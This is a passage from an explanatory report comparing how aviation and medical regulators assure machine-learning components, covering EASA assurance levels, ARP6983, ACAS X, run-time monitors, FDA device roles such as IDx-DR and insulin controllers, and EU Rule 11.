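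Aviation gives less credit for independence than the car industry does. If levels D, C, B and A count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, a single part needs 4 for a hazard classed as catastrophic, while two independent parts need a total of 6. For a hazard classed as hazardous, a single part needs 3 and two parts need a total of 4. In cars, the parts' grades only have to add up to the original grade. These numbers are only labels, and the step from C to B may not take the same work as the step from B to A. Still, an aircraft maker that adds a monitor has to produce more assurance in total than it would for one fully graded part. Adding a monitor is worthwhile when the learned part could never reach A.

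### EASA's limits on learned parts

EASA, the European regulator, has also set a maximum grade for learned parts. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA said it would initially accept only applications in which the learned part contains no items at level A or B. Parts trained by unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels, can only be at level D. The agency said it set these limits because it has little experience of such systems in operation and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet.

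For a catastrophic hazard, the learned part must be at grade C, because C is both the highest grade it can reach and the lowest the rules allow. A conventional monitor would then have to reach A. The two parts can't both be at B, because the learned part can't reach that grade. For a hazardous failure, the learned part can be at C or D.

EASA also rules out lowering the level of items inside a learned part, which it calls an "AI/ML constituent". A constituent can include the conventional code that prepares the network's inputs and processes its outputs, so a maker could not lower the network's level by adding a small output check inside the same constituent. Read narrowly, the rule does not apply to a split between the network and a separate monitor outside the constituent. A stricter reading might rule that out too, so a maker relying on the split would need EASA's agreement early in the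 project.

Under EASA's concept paper, an applicant that cannot fully meet the objectives on explaining the model or assuring the learning process can add "safety risk mitigation". The main example is a conventional monitor that checks the learned part's output and can disable the system and hand over to a traditional backup. Another is a switch that lets the user turn off a function whose errors have become distracting. EASA expects such measures to be needed more often as the learned part gains authority or becomes more critical. But a monitor can make up for only part of the missing evidence, and it cannot make up for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments.

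### Assistance, teaming and advanced automation

A second European scale classifies systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. It helps the person perceive or understand a situation in Level 1A and choose what to do in 1B. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person oversees it throughout and can override it. The two cooperate in 2A and collaborate more closely in 2B. At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority. A person safeguards it from a distance in 3A, and nobody supervises it in 3B. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, adds a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information but don't deal directly with a user or feed into a decision.

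This scale does not distinguish learned components that act from those that monitor. A monitor that warns the pilot of other aircraft is Level 1, and so is a component that suggests a radio frequency. If the monitor can also steer the aircraft away and the pilot can override it, it is Level 2. One that takes over from an unconscious pilot seems to be Level 3, even though it would do nothing on almost every flight.

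How much authority a system has is also separate from how critical it is to safety. EASA notes that a Level 1A system can be safety-critical, in which case its assurance level depends on the harm it could cause. For example, a display that misleads a pilot landing in fog can cause a crash even though the pilot makes every decision.

EASA proposed the first formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and EASA describes them as detailed specifications that answer the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 of the Act brings those requirements into aviation law, and Regulation 2026/1744 contains a further aviation amendment. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's aim of encouraging "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*,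 state that the rulemaking builds on the 2024 concept paper, so that paper's limits on criticality are the natural starting point for the rules.

None of this is in force. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still listed it as awaiting responses to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), an article on the aviation news site AVweb. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each area, such as airworthiness, pilot licensing and air traffic control, but had not published it by September. In the meantime, EASA applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules were not written to cover.

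EASA has begun to explore Level 3, though only in guidance. The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring that a human would otherwise do.

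The same post describes a new allowance for "net safety benefit". Hazard analysis normally counts the harm a system could do when it fails but not the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, the required assurance level could drop by one step for a system shown to make flying safer overall, though never where failure would be catastrophic and never below a set minimum. Learned monitors could gain most from this, because their purpose is to prevent accidents. For example, a monitor that would otherwise need level B might need only level C, which machine learning could meet.

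### ARP6983 and the constituent

A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, is writing the industry standard that would tell engineers how to produce the new evidence, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, summarises the seventh draft. In that draft, the first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning on labelled examples and do not change in service. It applies only up to level C and leaves out information security and human factors. A maker must still do the ordinary hazard assessment first, and cannot use the standard for a learned part that the assessment places above level C.

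This draft treats the machine learning constituent as the unit of assurance. A constituent is one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. Engineers follow a new process for the constituent and continue to use ARP4754 and DO-178C for everything outside it. EASA draws the new process as a W because it joins two of the V-shaped diagrams engineers use for ordinary development.

For a network that finds runways in camera images, the process would go roughly as follows. Engineers first take the requirements for the constituent and define the conditions in which it has to work, such as the range of distances, light, weather and runway markings. They use these to derive requirements for the data, then collect and label images, check that the collection represents the defined conditions, and keep the test images separate from the training images. The first V ends with training the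 network and measuring its performance on the test images. In the second V, engineers turn the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft, show that the conversion has not changed its behaviour unacceptably, and test the result against the original requirements.

The declared conditions and the data replace the low-level requirements used for ordinary software. Engineers cannot explain why the network responded as it did to one image, but they can show that the image lay within the declared conditions and that the network performed well across them. SAE International and EUROCAE call this approach performance-based, and it is closer to a test of results than anything in DO-178C.

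Relying on performance again raises the problem of how long to test. For large aircraft, the usual limit is one failure in 100,000 flight hours for major failures, which call for level C, and one in ten million for hazardous failures, which call for level B. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $\lambda$ takes $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need one year to show the first limit and a century to show the second. Aviation authorities do not assign failure rates to software in this way, and the committee says it stopped at level C out of caution about a new technology. Even so, performance tests alone would probably not be enough to certify a network much above that level.

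EASA and the committee both set the limit at level C for aircraft, but they differ slightly on ground systems. Air traffic software has its own scale, on which SWAL 2 is equivalent to level C. The committee's draft covers software up to SWAL 2, while EASA's 2024 paper stops one level below that.

The work has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December for the standard and June 2027 for a companion report on reinforcement learning. The page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which fits poorly with a first issue limited to models that stay fixed. The committee's slides more usefully treat a model in service as software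 that either qualifies or does not.

### The FAA's roadmap and the order of roles

The FAA, the American regulator, has published a plan but no levels or specifications of its own. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned AI", which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing afterwards. The FAA expects to assure learned AI at the design stage, largely with existing processes and industry standards such as ARP6983. Learning AI would need assurance throughout its life. The agency wants to gain experience with low-risk uses before it allows more critical ones.

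The FAA warns against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people are responsible. This starting point differs noticeably from EASA's "human-AI teaming", but the two agencies may well ask for similar evidence about the same product.

Together, these documents open the way first to learned components that advise, or that monitor and warn. Components that act under a pilot's oversight come next, at low or moderate criticality. EASA expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic" and mentions systems that support human decisions or find patterns in large datasets. One finalist for an award at EASA's AI conference in September 2026 was a cockpit program by Kairós Aeroespacial that helps a crew compare options. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

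EASA based its three levels on industry forecasts, and says they match the staged approach that most companies were already planning, from assistance to teaming to autonomy. Part of the pattern may therefore come from what companies thought they could build and sell. But EASA also reports in its 2024 concept paper that aviation's high safety standards have led some applicants to move from machine learning back to knowledge-based AI, which reasons from facts and rules that people wrote down. This suggests that the rules have an effect of their own.

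### ACAS X, the computed monitor

Aviation has already accepted one safety monitor whose behaviour nobody wrote by hand. It is a newer version of the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. The system acts as a monitor over the pilots and air traffic controllers, who normally keep aircraft apart. The established version, TCAS II, uses a large set of hand-written rules, and changing one rule can disrupt how others work.

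For its successor, ACAS X, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a computer work out the logic. They first modeled an encounter between two aircraft. The state $s$ includes their relative height, their climb rates, the time until they are close horizontally, and the current instruction. The model gives the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that instruction $a$ will lead from state $s$ to state $s'$ in the next second, allowing for the chance that pilots respond late or the other aircraft turns. The engineers also set a cost $C(s,a)$, which is very high for a collision and much lower for an alert or reversing an earlier instruction.

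The computer then solved

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

in which $Q(s,a)$ is the total cost to expect after giving instruction $a$ in state $s$. It started from the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and worked backwards. The result is a table of costs. In flight, the equipment estimates the state, looks up the nearest entries, interpolates between them and picks the instruction with the lowest cost.

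RTCA published DO-385, the standard for the large-aircraft version, in 2018, and the FAA adopted it as a basis for approving equipment. The table fits the old rules well because it never changes in flight, the code that reads it is short and traceable, and DO-178C already has provisions for data that control how a program behaves. Developers can also test the table in millions of simulated encounters and look up the entry that produced any strange instruction.

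ACAS X is therefore a weak precedent for neural networks. Engineers specified how aircraft move and a penalty for each outcome, then calculated the table from these rather than fitting it to examples of good instructions. Someone who disagrees with an instruction can trace it to a probability or a penalty and dispute that number. The developers used recorded radar data to build realistic encounters and tune the penalties, so the table depends partly on data, but it is closer to a specified component than to a learned one.

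The neural version came later, to save memory. The table for ACAS Xu, a variant for drones that can also turn left or right, takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Kyle Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. These networks became a favourite test case for research on proving properties of neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues examined 45 of them, each with 300 neurons. Such a network has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of active neurons, far too many to check one by one. The team's method rules out large groups of combinations at once. They used it to prove that some desired properties hold for every input in a given range, and to find inputs for which others fail.

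Unlike most learned components, these networks could be checked against a known right answer, the one in the table. In 2021 a group from Airbus and French research institutes used this in a hybrid design that runs the network wherever a proof shows that its answers agree acceptably with the table, and keeps the relevant pieces of the table for everywhere else. The compressed networks still remained research, partly because of the grade they would need. For TCAS II, the FAA rates a misleading instruction to climb or descend as a hazardous failure, which normally means level B. A network that replaced the table would therefore start one level above what EASA and ARP6983 allow. Its role as a monitor would not help, because its own mistakes could cause two aircraft to collide.

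### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269 is aviation's closest equivalent to the car industry's practice of having a graded checker supervise an ungraded planner. The standards body ASTM International first published it in 2017 for drones and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems generally. It turns the Simplex idea into a standard practice and adds an input manager, which checks the data that the other safety parts rely on. Engineers assure everything except the untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, to the level the hazard requires.

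Consider a drone that a network flies and that must not leave a fenced area. The monitor has to switch while the drone still has room to stop. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$, braking deceleration $a$ and position error $e$, it must act once the distance to the fence falls to

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e.$$

An aircraft flying at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 37.5 metres while braking at 3 metres per second squared. With 5 metres added for error, the monitor must intervene at least 50 metres before the boundary of the permitted area. A reviewer can trace each of these terms to a requirement and test it. But the monitor protects only against leaving the area, so the network can still fly the aircraft into a crane inside it.

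F3269 does not remove the minimum level in ARP4754, so a maker that has to follow both would still need level C for the network if a joint failure could be catastrophic. F3269 is easier to use on small aircraft, where authorities accept less assurance because fewer people are at risk. Under FAA guidance, the smallest class of aeroplanes, typically light ones with a single piston engine, normally needs only level C even when a failure would be catastrophic. A large airliner needs level A for the same failure. A learned component limited to level C could therefore be used for a critical function in a light aircraft long before it could be in an airliner.

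### Traffic detectors and landing aids

Two kinds of learned product have come closest to approval, and both use cameras. Traffic detectors look for other aircraft, including those without a transponder, which electronic systems can miss. Landing aids find the runway in the image and calculate the aircraft's position relative to it. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list both among the uses for airworthiness and flight operations.

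The Swiss company Daedalean developed a visual landing system in a joint study with EASA, and it became a worked example in the agency's concept paper. Daedalean also developed PilotEye, a traffic detector for light aircraft, with the avionics maker Avidyne, and the two companies sought approval in the US and Europe.

Under ordinary hazard analysis, the traffic detector is much easier to approve than the landing aid. Pilots already have to look out for other aircraft, so if the detector misses one, they are no worse off than without it, as long as they have not come to rely on it and stopped looking. A false alarm distracts them somewhat. A landing aid that places the runway 30 metres too far left can lead an aircraft into the ground if the pilot follows it in poor visibility. That failure is at least hazardous on a large aircraft, so the aid would need level B or an independent check. This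 reasoning favours functions that do little harm when they fail, whether or not they are monitors, and a warning added to an existing duty is usually such a function.

Approval has still been slow. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that a learned traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. In its conference paper that September, EASA mentioned no approved system and described aircrew assistance as a use the industry was exploring. Landing aids are further behind. Airbus had a test A350 land automatically using cameras and image recognition in 2020, but that was a demonstration with test pilots on board and needed no certificate for carrying passengers.

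## How the stated purpose of medical software sets its role

In aviation, the evidence an applicant needs depends on the harm a part could do. The FDA also weighs harm, but it starts from the purpose the maker states for the product. A company could sell the same trained network as an aid that marks suspicious areas on a scan, as an alert for urgent cases, or as a test that gives a result without a specialist. Each purpose has its own legal definition, limits and evidence requirements.

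### How one device opens a role to others

In the US, a type of device that nobody sold before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, the highest, regardless of its risk. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022), an order about insulin controllers, explains how such a device can reach a lower class. A maker that can't point to a similar earlier device can request a "De Novo" classification. If the FDA agrees that the risks are manageable, it moves the device down, often to class II. It also writes a definition of the new type and a list of "special controls", the conditions that every class II device of that type must meet.

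Other makers can then seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to the first one, called the "predicate". The new device must have the same intended purpose. Its technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The first company to open a role negotiates its definition and special controls with the FDA. This saves competitors much of that work, but it also binds them to the same limits. A competitor whose network could do more than the definition allows has to stay within it or open a new class at its own expense. Companies therefore have a reason to choose existing roles, whether or not machine learning would help patients most in those roles.

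### Four roles for software that reads images

By 2020 the FDA had defined several kinds of software for reading medical images. They differ mainly in how much of the clinician's decision they take over.

| Role | What the software provides | What the clinician still does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection aid | Marks on areas that may be abnormal | Reads the whole image and makes the diagnosis | Clinicians read images better with it |
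| Diagnosis aid | An assessment of an abnormality, such as a cancer score | Makes the diagnosis and chooses treatment | Clinicians read images better with it |
| Triage and notification | An early alert about a possibly urgent image | Reads every image, flagged or not | Accuracy of the alerts and time saved |
| Autonomous diagnosis | A result that no specialist checks | Acts on the result | Accuracy in a clinical trial |

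A detection aid might circle a possible lung nodule, but by definition it cannot recommend a diagnosis or sort patients by urgency. A diagnosis aid can describe how suspicious the nodule looks. A separate definition covers products that both find and assess abnormalities.

Makers of these aids generally have to run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software. The result depends on the clinicians as well as the network, so an accurate network could fail if radiologists ignored it, and a less accurate one could pass if it caught what they tend to miss.

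Triage software has stricter limits. The first product of this type was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which the FDA authorised in February 2018. It checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist if it finds any. Under the definition, triage software may flag an image to clinicians as urgent, but it may not mark the suspicious spot or remove a case from the reading queue. Radiologists still have to read every image in the usual way.

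Because of these limits, triage software is close to a pure monitor, and its maker can usually do without a reader study. If the software misses a stroke, the patient waits about as long as they would have without it. A false alarm, however, delays other scans by moving one to the front of the queue. A company whose network could plausibly make diagnoses may well start with triage because triage requires less evidence.

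### The autonomous retinal test

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes and send the images to a server. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, if the images are good enough, the software reports either that it has found more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be retested in 12 months.

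The software acts rather than monitors because its result determines by default who sees a specialist, though it doesn't decide on treatment. The specialist can correct a false positive, but a patient with a false negative may not be checked again for a year, so missing disease is the more serious error.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites to test the software. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, and the company locked it before the trial began. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same patients, and expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's results.

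The team could compare the two sets of results for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. For part of the trial, the researchers recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more disease. After correcting for this, they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

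The software's sensitivity and specificity both exceeded the targets discussed with the FDA, which were 85% and 82.5% respectively. The specificity result is convincing, since its 95% confidence interval starts at 88.3%. The interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial does not rule out a true sensitivity somewhat below the target. Another 40 people had no usable expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

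Missing about one case in eight would be unacceptable for an aircraft part whose failure could cause a crash, but it is easier to accept in screening for diabetic eye disease because many patients would otherwise not be examined at all. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Earlier studies found that ophthalmologists detected only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard, though comparisons between studies are rough. The software also did better on severe disease, detecting all 16 people with the most advanced form.

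The FDA limits the risk partly by keeping the software's permitted use narrow. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics in *IDx-DR*, restricts the test to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It also warns doctors not to rely on the test for any other disease. That warning is necessary because a patient might assume that a clear result means healthy eyes. In the trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

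The product also contains its own monitor, a separate learned algorithm that checks image quality before the diagnosis. It rejected the images of 33 people, ten of whom had more than mild disease. It would therefore be dangerous to treat a missing result as a negative one, so clinics have to retest or refer people whose images fail.

The special controls for this type of device require the maker to describe the algorithm, analyse hazards and document how it tested the software. The maker also has to provide clinical data on accuracy and show that the training it gives users enables ordinary staff to take usable images. The controls don't require a written reason for each weight in a network. A machine learning system that acts can therefore be marketed as a medical device with evidence that would not satisfy DO-178C's requirements for tracing aircraft code.

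The test is somewhat easier to inspect because it has separate detectors for signs that eye specialists also use, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another learned algorithm combines the detectors' outputs, but an engineer can at least see which detector responded.

Authorisation opened the new class to later devices, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time. One of them is AEYE-DS, which the FDA (2022) cleared under the same regulation. The precedent gave the company a known target and a simpler application, but the special controls require clinical data from later devices too. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total.

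Removing the specialist also changes who is responsible for mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the results, which the paper calls exceptional. The maker of a detection aid has less reason to accept such liability, because the clinician who reads the image still makes the diagnosis.

### Advice outside device law

Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device at all. Congress created this exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation of it. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

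1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

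Software that ranks arthritis treatments using a patient's diagnosis and published guidelines can meet all four conditions, in which case its maker needs no FDA clearance. Software that gives the same advice directly to patients remains a device, because the third condition covers only health professionals.

The first condition keeps all the image-reading roles inside device law, along with much of what monitors do, since monitoring usually involves repeated measurements. The FDA (2026) treats a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings are also a pattern, even if the software takes them from the patient's record rather than directly from a sensor. Routine vital signs from separate appointments are generally not a pattern.

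Congress wrote this condition into the statute, and the FDA notes that it has regulated such products as devices for many years. The condition also has a practical basis, because a doctor can compare a potassium level with a guideline but cannot easily check what a network has found in thousands of points on a heart trace.

A learned component can still qualify if it works on ordinary medical information and its maker discloses enough. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the method, the data and the results of clinical validation in plain language. The software should also show the doctor which facts about the patient matter and what information is missing.

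In one of the FDA's examples, machine learning software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the patient's records. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the advice. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information the software used or which variables influenced the recommendation, and the maker gives too little detail about the training and test data.

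### Urgent alarms after the 2026 revision

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options, which was awkward when only one made medical sense. The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software otherwise qualifies.

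Law firms have described this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats such software as potentially outside the device definition. Covington says the FDA still interprets the statute the same way and has only chosen not to enforce it. The guidance supports Covington's reading, because in it the FDA still says that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third condition. The practical effect today is similar, but the FDA could resume enforcement more easily than Congress could change the statute.

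The FDA's treatment of urgent alerts has also caused confusion. In 2022 the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions could not meet the third condition, and critics objected that the statute doesn't mention urgency there. In January 2026 the FDA removed most of that language and placed the limit under the fourth condition. Cooley says the concern now falls under both conditions, while Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists "subtle changes" for time-critical software. An article in the National Law Review noted that the 6 January text still had some of the old wording under the third condition, perhaps by mistake.

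The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete that wording, and under the reissued text, software that raises urgent alerts is still a device. The agency does not accept that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" meets the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also worries that people under time pressure rely too heavily on automated suggestions. Its examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. The correction was incomplete, because several examples still cite "Criterion 3 or 4", but software that fails either condition is a device.

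The FDA does not define how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical, but its examples give some idea. Software that estimates the risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can escape enforcement, but software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours cannot. Similarly, software that recommends care for chronic back pain can escape enforcement, but software that recommends care for back pain after an accident cannot. A maker also can't avoid the limit by having the software read a radiologist's report instead of the scan. The FDA treats a stroke triage program that does this as a device because the decision to transfer the patient is urgent.

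The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a company could argue in court that a clinician can check some urgent recommendations in seconds. That argument would be stronger for a simple alarm with a visible threshold than for a learned one with hundreds of inputs. For now, a company that ignores the guidance risks enforcement.

The exclusion therefore favours software that advises over software that monitors. An alarm for patients who are getting worse usually analyses repeated measurements and requires a quick response, and each of these disqualifies it from the exclusion. Software that advises on an unhurried decision can avoid FDA review altogether. Some of this difference is sensible, since a doctor has time to catch bad advice about arthritis. But the maker of an alarm that uses machine learning must get clearance even if the alarm only adds a warning to the care that patients already receive.

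### Insulin controllers as specified actors

In diabetes care, software already acts without a person approving each dose. An automated insulin controller reads glucose measurements from a sensor and commands a pump to deliver insulin. In most systems the user still announces meals, but the controller adjusts the dose day and night.

Most controllers use algorithms that people specified. According to *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, most of those researchers have tested fall into three families. Some react to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Others predict glucose and choose a dose using equations for how the body responds to insulin. Fuzzy-logic controllers apply written rules of thumb to categories with gradual boundaries, such as "slightly high".

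Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, became the first device in the FDA's current class for these products in December 2019. According to the decision memo, which Innolitics reproduces, Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and can change or suspend the background flow of insulin every five minutes. It normally aims for 112.5 to 160 milligrams per decilitre, and users can select modes for sleep and exercise but cannot set their own targets. People who weigh less than 55 pounds or need less than 10 units of insulin a day should not use it. Tandem caps each automatic correction dose at 6 units and allows no more than one an hour.

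The trial behind the authorisation compared 112 people using Control-IQ with 56 using a pump and sensor without automatic control. Over six months, the Control-IQ group spent 71% of the time with blood sugar in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the other group spent 59%, a difference of nearly three hours a day. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

Written requirements make software faults easier to trace and repair, but they do not prevent them. The specified code still had serious faults, and the researchers had to pause the trial twice because of software problems. One fault caused the controller to stop background insulin or give correction doses when it should not have, and several people received too much insulin. Another wrongly suspended insulin for about 45 people, one of whom developed ketosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. Tandem fixed both with software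 patches during the trial.

The FDA was also unsure about rare harms. With only 168 people, the trial was too small to compare rates of severe events. The Control-IQ group had 13 reportable episodes of high blood sugar or ketosis, and the control group had two. The agency thought differences in reporting might explain this, but it ordered a study of at least 1,354 people for a year after the product went on sale.

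The special controls for this class require clinical data, testing with users, safe behaviour when communications fail, and a log of every command. The controller may take readings only from a cleared type of sensor and command only a cleared type of pump, unless the FDA agrees otherwise. The order does not distinguish between learned and specified algorithms. Later products in the class include Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm, an updated version of which the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, and a Medtronic product that the FDA (2026) cleared in February 2026.

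A developer could therefore apply to have a learned controller admitted to the class. Researchers at the University of Virginia have built one by training a neural network to reproduce the doses of their own advanced experimental controller, much as Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained networks to imitate the collision-avoidance table for drones. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports on the first trial, in which fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes stayed at a hotel and used each controller for 20 hours. Their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original.

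The network cut computing sixfold, which could let the controller run on a small pump. It did not control glucose any better than the controller it was trained to copy, and its builders had no reason to expect it to. Testing it for 20 hours with 15 people also reveals almost nothing about rare failures. The university said more research was needed before patients could use the network.

A later trial tested a much smaller network, about 11 kilobytes compared with 3,500 for the previous version. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that six adults used it at home for a week. The researchers found that 99% of its commands differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin. They found no differences when glucose was below 70, where extra insulin is most dangerous. If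 the controller gives a command every five minutes, the remaining 1% comes to about three doses a day, which a reviewer would want to examine closely.

As with the drone networks, engineers can check the network against the original controller it imitates. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia centre, sees letting the network keep learning from its wearer as a major attraction, but that would make the check unreliable. After a month of personal learning, a difference from the original controller could be either a mistake or an intended improvement.

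### Changes agreed in advance

A maker normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for learned components, because makers may want to retrain them whenever they have new data. IDx's 2018 application for its retinal test included a protocol that set how much the test's specifications, such as those affecting false positives and false negatives, could change before IDx needed to make a new submission.

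In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes to a device in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

Under guidance that the agency finalised for AI devices in December 2024, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes the maker expects to make, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a maker that wanted its retinal test to support a second camera would state how many new images it will collect, how it will retrain the network and how accurate the new version must be on patients whose data was not used to train it. If the new version missed that target, the maker could not release it under the plan.

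These plans suit components that engineers retrain and lock again. They can in principle cover a device that updates itself, but the maker must specify in advance how the device will test each update and when it will reject one. Kovatchev's personal insulin controller would need a way to test and reject updates for a single wearer, with far less data than a clinical trial provides.

A plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. The maker of a triage tool can use one to catch more strokes, but not to turn the tool into an autonomous test. A competitor may use only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved as its predicate, not a version changed under the plan. The FDA can therefore relax its control over updates without letting a device's role expand through a series of small changes.

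### Rule 11 in the European Union

European law also starts from the stated purpose, but it has no equivalent exclusion for advice that a clinician can check. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess software in all three classes.

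The rule separately puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Any other medical software is in class I.

Monitoring software and software that advises on life-or-death decisions can overlap. A sepsis alarm monitors vital signs, which would put it in class IIb, but it also gives doctors information about whether to start urgent treatment, which could put it in class III, higher than monitoring alone can place it. When more than one part of a rule applies, the maker has to use the strictest. The class therefore depends heavily on how the intended purpose is worded, and makers have an incentive to describe an alarm as monitoring.

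European rules can differ greatly from American ones. Software that ranks arthritis treatments may fall outside FDA regulation entirely but need review by a notified body in Europe. The US puts insulin controllers in class II, while another European rule puts closed-loop systems of this kind in class III. None of these rules depends on whether the software uses machine learning. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Regulation that would move some software into lower classes.

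### ADVOCATE, with one agent to supervise another

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is trying to open two new roles for AI in the care of people with heart failure. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* describes agents that care for patients between visits and can adjust medication, appointments, diet and exercise by themselves. It also calls for an AI "overseer" to monitor these agents once they are in use.

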